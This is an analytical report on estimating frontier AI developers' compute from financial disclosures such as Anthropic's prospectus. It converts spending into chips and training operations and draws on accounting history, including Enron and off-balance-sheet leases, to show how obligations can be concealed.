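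Even with the prospectus available, AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) had itemised contracts worth only $671.5 billion for Anthropic by 14 November, about $229 billion short of the official total. The same tracker lists $730.4 billion for OpenAI, which has published no filing to check that figure against. Anthropic's case suggests that the OpenAI figure could also be far too low, although OpenAI may have announced a larger share of its deals.

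### What the total contains

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the terms of the three largest cloud contracts in the 2 November version. The other amounts in this breakdown come from the leaked drafts, so they may have changed since.

| Part | Amount | Period or terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
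| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |
| Broadcom chip leases | $161.2 billion | Neither side can cancel unless the other defaults |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | About six years |
| SpaceX | Up to $84.5 billion | To 2029, on 90 days' notice |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Conditional |
| Remainder, by subtraction | About $267 billion | Probably in large part data centre leases |
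| Total | $895.4 billion | |

The first three amounts are minimums, and Anthropic can buy more. If it buys less than the agreed amount from Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. For example, if the shortfall is measured over the whole contract and Anthropic has bought $100 billion of Google's services by July 2033, it would owe another $21.3 billion for computing it never used.

A supplier can rely on a minimum only if it delivers. Sean notes that Anthropic can cancel any capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, and can end any of the three contracts if its supplier seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach. In either case, Anthropic would owe less but also have less computing capacity.

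The additional Google chip capacity is for 2028 to 2031. Anthropic could only estimate its cost, which suggests that the companies have not fixed a price. If the overall total excludes the $125 billion to $150 billion, as the table of obligations does, Anthropic's expected spending on contracted capacity is already above $1 trillion.

The payments are spread over almost two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule in the 10 November version:

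- $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026;
- $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, including the first year;
- almost all of the remaining $449.3 billion between 2031 and 2045.

Half of the headline figure therefore pays for capacity that Anthropic will use after 2030, some of it in buildings whose chips nobody has designed yet. Global Data Center Hub found that some of the power agreements last 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases. The $70.7 billion is much more informative than the $900.9 billion for a regulator who wants to know how large the next models could be.

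The total also includes separate payments for different parts of the same computing capacity. Rent for an empty building, a lease on the chips to be installed in it and a contract for its electricity are three commitments, but together they provide one data centre's worth of compute.

Anthropic filed another amendment on 17 November, two days before its shares began trading, so the $900.9 billion is not necessarily the final figure.

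### Commitments that may lapse

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%, is conditional. The filing's definition, quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), covers arrangements that one side has a right to end and arrangements that will begin only if conditions are met, such as "the counterparty’s ability to secure financing, facilities, or regulatory approvals".

Many of these conditions depend on the supplier. Nscale has promised only its best efforts to raise the money it needs. Lambda has to secure a lease on its facility, and if it fails, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment ends. The AMD deal depends on agreed prices and financing, among other terms. If the market for data centre debt tightened, Anthropic could lose a large part of this capacity even if its own plans stayed the same.

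Almost none of this affects the coming year. On 2 November, Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion within twelve months. Only $4.3 billion of that was conditional, which leaves about $65.5 billion of fairly firm spending. Anthropic can cover this with the roughly $132 billion of cash and short-term investments it had at the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public.

The SpaceX contract is hard to place in this scheme. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that the two SpaceX agreements will cost a combined $3.1 billion or so a month once SpaceX has delivered everything. Anthropic could exit the first by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. If it stayed in both, June through September 2027 would cost about $12.4 billion, nearly three times the conditional amount for the whole year. Anthropic must therefore either count those payments as firm or leave them out of its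 total. Leaving them out would fit the usual treatment of contracts that either side can end. The total would then exclude most of the $84.5 billion, and the unexplained remainder in the breakdown above would grow by the same amount.

AIStockWire sorted its list by how easily Anthropic could leave each contract, marking $441.7 billion as non-cancelable and about $218 billion as partly cancelable. The partly cancelable total is close to Anthropic's $213.8 billion, although the two definitions may not match. If they do match, nearly all the contracts missing from the tracker are non-cancelable. That would make sense, because suppliers whose contracts have conditions attached tend to publicise them to raise money, while an ordinary lease with a private landlord may never be announced.

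### Spending that commitments leave out

A table of long-term commitments can also understate a developer's compute. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $5.0 billion for compute under short-term commitments. Anthropic told investors that this capacity "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts.

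According to Cape Fear Advisors, the filing's table of longer-term obligations lists $5.2 billion for the fourth quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028. The fourth-quarter amount is close to the $4.9 billion that Anthropic spent in the third quarter on everything except short-term compute. A prediction of the company's computing bill based on the table would therefore have been about right for the long-term half but would have left out the short-term half.

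The table also leaves out leases that have not started and contracts signed after September, which is why Anthropic's twelve-month figure of $69.8 billion is more than twice what the table implies for the same period. Anthropic's figure is the better guide, but it cannot include short-term capacity that the company has not yet ordered.

The $5.0 billion can be checked against SpaceX's accounts. SpaceX reported that one unnamed buyer, "Customer B", provided $5.03 billion of its third-quarter revenue, or 34.5%, and Bloomberg reported that Customer B is Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors points out that neither company's filing makes the connection, and the two sums could match by chance. Still, such a close match makes it likely that most of the short-term compute came from SpaceX. Oddly, the rules required SpaceX to report the revenue from a contract that barely appears in its customer's commitments.

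Short-term compute accounted for about half of the spending but a smaller share of the capacity, because Anthropic pays more for it. Anthropic has not published how much more, but if the premium were 50%, the $5.0 billion would have bought about 41% of the quarter's computing. A higher premium would make that share smaller.

Anthropic says it buys short-term compute when demand is high and plans to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity as its own facilities open. Switching to long-term contracts may therefore increase its future commitments even if its computing use stays the same.

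### Chips, power and training

The prospectus is much more precise about money than about computing capacity. For most of the large contracts, readers can learn the supplier and the type of chip. The Broadcom leases are for Google's TPUs, the xAI contracts are for Nvidia chips, and AMD will supply its own. The main published accounts of the filing give no total for chips or electrical power. For quantities, readers have to go back to the earlier announcements, which AllMind collected. These mention up to one million TPUs from Google, up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, up to one gigawatt of Nvidia systems through Microsoft, and about 325,000 Nvidia chips at SpaceX's two sites. Most of these are upper limits, and all predate the contracts that roughly doubled some of the dollar figures. The Information's count of 14.8 gigawatts also predates the prospectus and was compiled by reporters.

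Unlike Google and Meta, Anthropic disclosed how it uses its compute. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to research and development, and that Anthropic estimated less than a third went to serving customers. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, or 27% of the total, which leaves at most $6.5 billion for research and development.

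Kahn also reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute for research and development in the same six months, which cannot be right if the whole compute bill was $8.9 billion. The $9.7 billion is probably the entire research and development budget, including salaries.

The $6.5 billion is an upper limit on spending for training, and actual spending may be much lower. Research compute is also used for experiments, testing models, generating training data and runs that the company abandons. The main accounts of the prospectus do not separate these uses or give a figure for the compute used to train any model.

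The split also describes only the past, so it would be unsafe to apply the first-half share to the $900.9 billion, which Anthropic has not divided between training and serving customers. The $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter was a response to high customer demand, so the share that went to research has probably fallen since June.

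## Converting dollars into chips and training compute

Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 under contracts it has already signed. To estimate how large a model that money could train, a reader has to convert it into chips, convert the chips into arithmetic operations, and then work out what share of those operations goes into a single training run. Companies rarely publish the figures needed for these steps, so each step adds uncertainty.

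For a developer that pays *D* dollars over some period, the conversion runs as follows.

| Step | Formula | Main uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip-hours, *H* | *D* ÷ *p* | The price *p* of one H100 for one hour |
| H100-equivalents, *N* | *H* ÷ hours in the period | Whether all the capacity had arrived |
| Megawatts | *N* ÷ *e* | The number *e* of H100-equivalents that a megawatt can run |
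| Operations, *O* | *H* × 3,600 × *R* × *u* | The chip's peak rate *R* per second, and the fraction *u* of it achieved (utilisation) |
| Research and development operations | *O* × *r* | The share *r* of computing that does not serve customers |
| Operations in the largest run | *O* × *r* × *f* × *m* | The share *f* of research computing that goes into final runs, and the largest run's part *m* of that |

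The megawatt step is optional. Readers can use it to start from a published power figure when there is no dollar figure, or to check one against the other.

SpaceX's prospectus discloses a contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month. At $2 per H100-hour, that buys 625 million chip-hours, enough to run about 860,000 H100s continuously through a month of about 730 hours. At $4, it is enough for about 430,000.

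### Prices per chip-hour and per gigawatt

Developers have paid prices above and below that range. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), one-year rentals of an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024. By August 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis had found three-year contracts at $1.30 an hour. Prices then rose, and by May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the year's rise at about 30%.

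Newer chips cost more per hour but do more work. In the same 2025 survey, Nvidia's GB200 cost $3.30 an hour, and Epoch AI counts one GB200 as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so the price per H100-equivalent was again $1.30. Dividing a payment by the number of physical chips therefore makes a modern data centre look much more expensive than it is.

Short or flexible contracts cost far more. From October 2026, Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips. If these are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, they amount to about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and the price is $4.50 per H100-equivalent-hour.

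Anthropic's price is harder to determine because its share of Colossus II is unpublished. If Anthropic received only Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, it would be paying about $6.10 an hour per H100-equivalent. If it received all of the roughly 325,000 chips mentioned in earlier announcements, and those outside Colossus 1 were Blackwells, it would have about 545,000 H100-equivalents at $3.10 an hour. The $2 case therefore does not fit this contract. At that price, Anthropic would have rented more than 60% of the 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the two sites.

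At the other extreme, Epoch AI estimates that an H100-equivalent-hour on Google's own chips costs the company less than $1, since it designs its TPUs and pays no cloud company's profit margin. A billion dollars could therefore represent more than six times as much computing at Google as at a developer paying $6.10 per hour.

Spending can also be converted into power capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt at the end of 2025. At that density, renting a gigawatt for a year costs about $15.6 billion at $2 an hour and $31 billion at $4, so the SpaceX payment would cover roughly 0.96 gigawatts at the lower rate or 0.48 at the higher. OpenAI seems to have paid somewhat less. It reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. That works out to about $13 billion to $14.5 billion per gigawatt-year,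 depending on how steadily the capacity grew.

These are yearly rents, not building costs. Kohli and colleagues' range for the one-time cost of a data centre with servers works out at $21 billion to $31 billion per gigawatt. Press reports often quote a "cost per gigawatt" without specifying whether they mean yearly rent, the cost of building, or the total for a whole contract.

The computing power per megawatt also varies with the age of the chips. Epoch AI allows 1,453 watts for each installed H100 and 2,090 for each GB200, which gives about 690 H100-equivalents per megawatt for the H100 and 1,210 for the GB200. Amazon's Trainium2, which Anthropic uses heavily, comes to about 750. A company that quotes gigawatts may mean the computing equipment alone or the whole site with its cooling, which can draw 1.1 to 1.7 times as much.

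### From chips to operations

An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on less precise 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) describes the convention for H100-equivalents, which compares chips by their 8-bit rates. This works for comparing fleets, but it overstates the operations in many training runs, because a developer training in 16-bit arithmetic can reach at most half the 8-bit rate.

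Training in 8 bits was still unusual in 2025. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found only one model in their sample, MiniMax-M2, whose developer had said it was trained in 8 bits.

Confusing the two rates produces large errors. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates the chips that Brazil or Mexico would need by assuming a peak of 2,000 trillion operations a second and a utilisation of 55.2%. This implies 1,104 trillion operations a second per chip, more than an H100 can do in 16-bit arithmetic even at full speed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports an average of 558 trillion per chip for models trained on 128 H100s. At that rate, the Brazilian or Mexican project would need about 700 H100s for 150 days, twice the estimate of roughly 350.

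The *Deep Ignorance* rate is 56% of the 16-bit peak, which is high. That run took about five days on a small cluster, whereas thousands of chips spend more of their time waiting for one another. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes an open model trained on up to 512 Nvidia A100s, reports that utilisation averaged about 21% during pre-training and 31% in its best stretches. It stayed well below 10% in the later rounds of training.

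*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss model, estimates that training the 70-billion-parameter version took 6.74 × 10^24 operations and about six million chip-hours. That implies a utilisation of 31%, measured against the 16-bit peak of the H100-class chips used. The six million hours exclude failures and downtime. With those included, the report estimates that a realistic run would occupy 4,096 chips for about 90 days, or 8.8 million chip-hours, which lowers utilisation to 21%. An estimate of compute that starts from a payment should use the lower figure, because a tenant generally also pays for the hours when a cluster is down.

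Researchers who study the largest runs assume similar values. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses 40%, while Denain and Wu use 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections. A range of 15% to 40% covers most of this evidence.

A useful benchmark is the number of chips needed for 10^26 operations, the legal threshold in California. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) puts it at around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. But the formula gives 38,000 chips, using 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, 989 trillion operations a second per chip and the same utilisation. With 8-bit arithmetic, it gives 19,000.

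An estimate of 60,000 chips at the stated 34% utilisation implies a peak of about 630 trillion operations a second per chip. Heim and colleagues did not state the peak they used. The implied figure is close to twice the older A100's 312 trillion, so they may have counted an H100 as two A100s, although the H100's 16-bit peak is a little more than three times the A100's. They may instead have allowed for chips that stand idle during the run. At the H100's normal peak, 60,000 chips correspond to 22% utilisation, almost exactly what the Apertus team would achieve after failures and downtime. The estimate of 60,000 is therefore a sensible planning figure, even though it does not follow from the stated 34%.

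### Epoch AI's estimates of who uses how much

Epoch AI has applied the same kind of chain to five developers. For each uncertain input it chooses a range of plausible values, draws from all the ranges many times, and reports the middle result along with the band that contains 90% of the results. Its estimates for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents, are:

| Developer | Middle estimate | 90% range | Main evidence |
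| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chip stock and a judgement about DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chip stock and a judgement about the lab's share |
| xAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | SpaceX's prospectus and data on its sites |

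The figures measure the computing capacity available to each developer, including any that sat idle. The ranges are narrower where disclosure is better. SpaceX described its data centres in a prospectus, and xAI's upper bound is a third higher than its lower one. For the laboratories inside Google and Meta, the upper bound is more than two and a half times the lower.

For OpenAI, Epoch AI starts from the disclosed 1.9 gigawatts and gives a 90% chance that this figure covers computing equipment only. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales mix, after a delay for installation. It then repeats the estimate using reported cloud spending, which directly tests the conversion from dollars to chips. For the end of 2025, the two methods almost agree, at 1.64 million from dollars and 1.74 million from power. For the end of 2024, the dollar method gives 506,000 and the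 power method 384,000. Spending figures cover a whole year, so when a company's bill more than doubles in that time, the dollar method requires a guess about how much of the growth came at the end.

The estimate for Anthropic has a weaker basis, mainly a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or 42% of OpenAI's bill. If both companies' spending grew smoothly through the year, the estimates imply that Anthropic was paying about $1.00 per H100-equivalent-hour by December, against $1.60 at OpenAI. Cheaper Amazon and Google chips, a late surge in Anthropic's capacity, or an error in the memo could each explain part of that gap.

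These estimates use securities filings mostly to set limits. Nvidia reported that "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue through cloud providers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, so this is evidence that OpenAI's spending is large, but the filing gives no figure. CoreWeave's report for the first quarter of 2026 shows that two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 45% and 20% of its $2 billion revenue, and no other customer reached 10%. Meta, which had a $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave, was therefore paying at most about $800 million a year at that point. At the price Epoch AI assumes for Meta, that would cover at most about 68,000 H100-equivalents.

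According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold a year at OpenAI.

Growth in spending is a poor measure of growth in computing because it can overstate or understate it. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year while its computing power roughly quadrupled, because new chips did more work per watt. In 2026, Anthropic faced higher rental prices and spent half of its third-quarter bill on expensive short-term contracts, so its computing may have grown more slowly than its spending.

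### What expense lines mix together

Unlike a list of commitments, an income statement records computing that a company has already used. But it sorts costs by business function, and no standard function corresponds to training.

OpenAI's 2025 accounts show $19 billion of research and development expense, of which only about $8 billion was for computing. The rest included staff and other costs. Treating the whole amount as spending on training compute would overstate that spending by a factor of about 2.4, even before separating experiments from finished models.

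Payments to a single supplier can also fall under several headings. Cape Fear Advisors, working from leaked accounts, found that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft. Research and development made up $19 billion of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs, so cost of revenue was at most $15 billion and Microsoft's share of it at most about $12 billion. OpenAI paid Microsoft nearly $17 billion in total, so several billion dollars must appear under other headings.

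Companies also account for the same activity differently. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic books all the revenue, pays for the computing and gives the cloud company a share. Until 2026 OpenAI booked only its 20% share of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models and did not pay for the computing. The same query therefore added to Anthropic's compute expense but not to OpenAI's. Epoch AI thinks this accounting choice could change its estimates for the two companies by 10% to 25%.

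Reported expenses also depend on whether a developer rents or owns its chips. A renter records the rent as an expense when it uses the chips, while an owner spreads the purchase price over several years as depreciation. SpaceX's AI business spent about $6 billion on Colossus in 2024. Depreciated over six years, that is $1 billion a year, but only about $300 million for 2024 because the first phase opened in September. SpaceX's AI segment also includes the social network X, so the segment's $1.18 billion of AI research and development expense in 2024 covers more than xAI's models.

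Anthropic's prospectus avoids some of these problems by giving a single figure for "compute and infrastructure". That figure was 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, based on the amounts in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

### Experiments, final runs and customers

The best evidence on how developers divide their computing comes from a mixture of leaks, company statements and prospectuses.

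| Developer and period | Serving customers | Research and development | Final runs, as a share of research compute spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Less than half | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | Unpublished |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $2.7 billion (40%) | $4.1 billion (60%) | Unpublished |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $2.4 billion (27%) | Up to $6.5 billion (73%) | Unpublished |
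| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | Not compared | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai), year to June 2025 | Not compared | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI split comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the 2025 Anthropic figures come from press reports that Epoch AI compiled. Denain and Wu calculated the last column. They took each company's spending on research computing and estimated how many operations went into the models it released, allowing about three months between spending and release. They then converted those operations back into dollars.

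All three companies spent most of their research money on other work: small-scale experiments, generating training data, and models that nobody outside the company ever used. The similarity is striking because OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either Chinese company, and the three operate under different rules.

The precise shares are less reliable because they depend on assumed rental prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour and utilisation. For reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, the article's main text gives a utilisation of 5% to 20%, but its appendix gives 1% to 10%. MiniMax's high share is due in large part to a video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the company's video models, its share falls to 12.2%, close to the other two.

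These are also shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because researchers spend time fixing faults and waiting between jobs. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of operations than of spending, by an unknown margin.

None of the final-run figures covers 2026, and the mix of research compute may have changed. Developers now use AI agents for much of their research work, and the computing those agents use also counts as research compute. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling about every month. Research compute spending can therefore pay for inference, the same kind of computing used to serve customers.

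These shares are the last inputs needed to convert dollars into training compute. The table assumes that a developer's entire computing budget is the SpaceX payment of $15 billion a year, although the real contract reportedly serves mainly Claude subscribers. It uses the H100's 16-bit peak, and multiplies the pessimistic values together in one case and the optimistic values in the other.

| Link | Low | High | Operations a year, low | Operations a year, high | Spread so far |
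| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price per H100-hour | $4 | $2 | 1.3 × 10^28 at full speed | 2.7 × 10^28 at full speed | 2 times |
| Utilisation | 15% | 40% | 2.0 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^28 | 5 times |
| Research share | 50% | 73% | 1.0 × 10^27 | 7.8 × 10^27 | 8 times |
| Final runs' share of research | 10% | 23% | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^27 | 18 times |
| Largest run's part of final runs | Half | All | 5.0 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^27 | 36 times |

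The low case is half of California's threshold, and the high case is eighteen times it. Both cases assume that the errors at every step point the same way, which is unlikely. If each pair of values marks a 90% range and the errors are independent, the combined 90% range is about 1.3 × 10^26 to 6.9 × 10^26, which is entirely above the threshold. The errors are not fully independent, however, because Denain and Wu's shares already contain assumptions about price and utilisation. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could also raise the upper figure.

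A developer can also depart from the usual split at any time. Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense. If the developer used every chip to train one model for nine months, the run would take between 1.5 × 10^27 and 8.0 × 10^27 operations. This range is an upper limit on what the payment could train, and a payment alone cannot support a firmer claim about training.

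The reverse calculation may be more useful to a regulator. On the same assumptions, 10^26 operations cost between about $140 million and $750 million, or 1% to 5% of the year's payments. Any developer with annual payments that large can therefore cross the threshold with a small part of its budget.

### Google and Meta

Spending cannot be converted directly into computing time for companies that own their chips. Rent pays for hours of computing, while capital spending pays for chips that work for years, the buildings that house them, and equipment unrelated to AI. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Frontier developers rent some of that capacity, which appears in their bills, but the capacity that Google and Meta keep for their own models does not appear in any company's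 bills.

For Google, Epoch AI therefore starts from chips. It estimates that 3.4 million of the company's five million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and calculates DeepMind's part as:

running chips × (*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*)

Here *c* is the share of Google's computing that goes to its cloud business, *a* is DeepMind's share of the cloud part, and *b* is its share of everything else. DeepMind is assigned some of the cloud part because that part includes businesses' use of its Gemini models through Google Cloud. With *c* at 50%, *a* at 35% and *b* at 57%, DeepMind's share is 46% of the total, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

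Only *c* comes from the company, which has not said whether *c* is a share of electricity, money or operations. The other two shares are Epoch AI's judgement. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training and research took about 40% of all Google's computing. Adding the chips that answer consumers' Gemini queries could bring DeepMind above half of the total, leaving none of the non-cloud half for search, advertising or anything else.

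Alphabet also reports an expense line called "Alphabet-level activities", which came to $16.76 billion in 2025, nearly 90% of OpenAI's research and development expense for the year. It consists mainly of shared AI research, mixed with legal, personnel and charitable costs. If half of it paid for computing at Google's low internal cost, DeepMind would have had more than a million H100-equivalents for research alone, a figure Epoch AI itself considers possibly too high. This is evidence that DeepMind's research is on OpenAI's scale, but it isn't enough to tell which of the two is larger.

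Meta has no cloud business to subtract, but its recommendation systems for posts and advertisements are an equally large competing use. These systems are themselves large AI models, and they support more than $200 billion of advertising a year. Epoch AI estimates that 1.7 million of Meta's 2.3 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and that the company's frontier laboratory had about half of that running capacity, with a range from a third to four-fifths.

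In early 2025 Meta forecast that most of that year's capital spending would support its "core business", including recommendation systems, and not generative AI. Epoch AI shows that this only weakly limits the frontier share. If core business took 51% of capital spending and AI of all kinds took 70%, the 30% that was not AI would all count as core business. Recommendation systems would then take 21% of the total, or 30% of the AI spending, and generative AI would take the other 70% of the AI spending. The frontier share would be smaller if core business took much more than 51%, and Meta did not give the exact figure.

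Even a known allocation would not reveal the size of a training run. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s that it said would train frontier models. The largest run it disclosed the following year, for Llama 4 Behemoth, a model it never released, used 32,000 H100s. That was about a third of the number in the cluster and less than 5% of the more than 700,000 H100-equivalents Meta owned at the end of 2024.

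## Checking for concealment: what accounting history shows

Estimates based on filings depend on companies reporting their obligations honestly. Some companies have lied about them, and many more have followed the rules while arranging their contracts to keep large obligations off the balance sheet. A regulator can prosecute a false statement, but lawful structuring requires closer reading of the filings or a better rule. Five episodes since the 1970s show how companies have used both methods, and each has a possible counterpart in AI computing.

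### Enron's outside owners

In the 1990s a US company could leave a special-purpose vehicle out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled the vehicle, invested equity worth at least 3% of the vehicle's assets and kept that money at risk. Enron, the energy trader, relied heavily on this rule. When problems with its accounts emerged in October 2001, its board set up an inquiry, and *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) reconstructed the main deals.

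One involved JEDI, an investment partnership that Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, had started in 1993 with $250 million each. The partners shared control, so Enron did not consolidate JEDI or show its debt. In 1997 Enron bought out CalPERS for $383 million and needed another independent partner, but could not find one. Instead Michael Kopper, who worked for Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, took charge of a new company called Chewco, which raised the money from three sources:

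| Source | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Loan from Barclays, which Enron guaranteed | $240 million |
| Advance from JEDI itself | $132 million |
| Equity | $11.5 million |

The equity came to 3% of the total, as the rule required, but Kopper supplied only about $125,000 of it. Barclays lent the rest, under documents that called the loans "certificates" and the interest "yield" so that Enron could describe them as equity. Barclays also wanted security, so JEDI paid $6.6 million into reserve accounts that the bank could claim. Because Barclays could recover that money, it was not at risk. That left at most $4.9 million of equity at risk, or 1.3% of the total, so Enron should have consolidated both Chewco and JEDI from the start. When it did so in November 2001, its reported debt rose by between $561 million and $711 million for each year from 1997 to 2000.

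Enron also used vehicles called the Raptors to hide losses. The Raptors promised to pay Enron if its stakes in other companies lost value. But their main assets were Enron's own shares and contracts for more of them, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. The arrangement supplied $532 million of the $650 million in pre-tax earnings that Enron reported for the second half of 2000. Then Enron's shares and investments fell together, and two of the Raptors could no longer pay. Just before the quarter ended in March 2001, Enron gave the vehicles more than $800 million of contracts for its own shares, which let it avoid reporting a loss of over $500 million.

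Enron timed some deals around its reporting dates. Shortly before the end of two quarters in the second half of 1999, it sold stakes in seven assets to partnerships that Fastow managed. It bought back five of them after the quarter had closed, and the partnerships made a profit every time, even when an asset seemed to have lost value. Powers and colleagues found some evidence that in three of these cases Enron had promised in advance to protect the partnerships from loss, which would mean it had not really sold the assets.

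Enron closed the Raptors in September 2001 and announced a $544 million charge on 16 October. Press reports about Fastow's partnerships led the board to ask what he had earned from them (at least $30 million). Within weeks, Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, re-examined Chewco. On 19 November Enron filed accounts showing about $13 billion of debt. The same day it told its bankers that it owed about $38 billion, according to a 2005 SEC staff report to Congress. Enron filed for bankruptcy in early December, and Fastow later pleaded guilty to fraud.

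The SEC's staff also described loans that Enron had disguised as trades. A bank paid an intermediary for future deliveries of a commodity, the intermediary paid Enron for the same deliveries, and Enron promised to buy the commodity from the bank for more than the intermediary had paid it. The price risks cancelled out, so Enron received cash up front and owed a larger payment later. Each contract looked like an ordinary trade, and the loan was visible only to someone who read all three together.

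Enron had disclosed that Fastow's partnerships existed and had given a good deal of factual information about their transactions. Powers and colleagues called these disclosures "obtuse" and found that they "did not communicate the essence of the transactions completely or clearly".

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, under which the SEC made companies explain their off-balance-sheet arrangements in a separate part of their annual reports. The accounting standard setters required most guarantors to record a guarantee at fair value from the start. In early 2003 they issued FIN 46, an interpretation that required whoever bore most of a thinly financed vehicle's expected losses or gains to consolidate it, regardless of who held the votes.

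### Leases that stopped just short of a line

Enron broke the 3% rule, but companies that designed their leases around the old accounting tests broke no rules. Under a 1976 standard, a tenant had to record a lease as debt if it met any of several tests, including lasting at least 75% of the asset's life or having payments with a present value of at least 90% of the asset's price. If the lease met none of the tests, the tenant recorded no debt. For a $1 billion building, a tenant whose payments had a present value of $900 million recorded a $900 million debt, while one whose payments were worth $899 million recorded none, provided the lease met no other test.

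Lawyers, banks and accountants built a business on structuring leases to stay off balance sheets. The SEC's staff reported that leases clustered just short of the thresholds for recording them. The staff examined the filings of 200 companies, the 100 largest and 100 chosen at random. These companies owed $206 billion on leases kept off their balance sheets and $16 billion on leases recorded on them. The staff estimated that unrecorded lease payments came to roughly $1.25 trillion across about 10,000 listed companies.

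That total is undiscounted. The staff calculated that discounting at 8% would reduce ten equal yearly payments to about 67% of their sum, and five such payments to about 80%, which suggests a present value of between $840 billion and $1 trillion. Companies had listed these obligations in footnotes all along, so the staff only had to add them up, as Congress had ordered. ASC 842, the current lease standard, brought most such obligations onto balance sheets in 2019, fourteen years after the staff recommended a change.

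The new standard has reduced this kind of structuring but not ended it. Christensen, Linsmeier and Wangerin studied companies whose borrowing costs are sensitive to their reported debt in *Do Reporting Incentives and Consequences Change under the New Lease Accounting Standard?* Under the old rule, these companies had a stronger incentive than others to use operating leases, and under ASC 842 they still had that incentive, though it was weaker. They also shortened the period over which they owed minimum payments, which lowers the liability they record. This is the most direct evidence that companies shorten leases to improve their balance sheets.

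Other companies reduced their leasing. Li and Venkatachalam (2024), in *Leasing Loses Altitude While Ownership Takes Off*, found that listed airlines cut their use of operating leases by 7 to 10 percentage points relative to private airlines and bought aircraft instead. This happened between 2016 and 2018, after the rule was issued but before it took effect. *Capitalization versus Disclosure* found that operating leases fell across US companies when the rule arrived, mainly at those that had gained most from keeping them off the balance sheet. According to *Capital Structure Effects Associated with the New Lease Accounting Standard*, companies affected by the rule also cut their other debt by 7% to 10% relative to unaffected ones.

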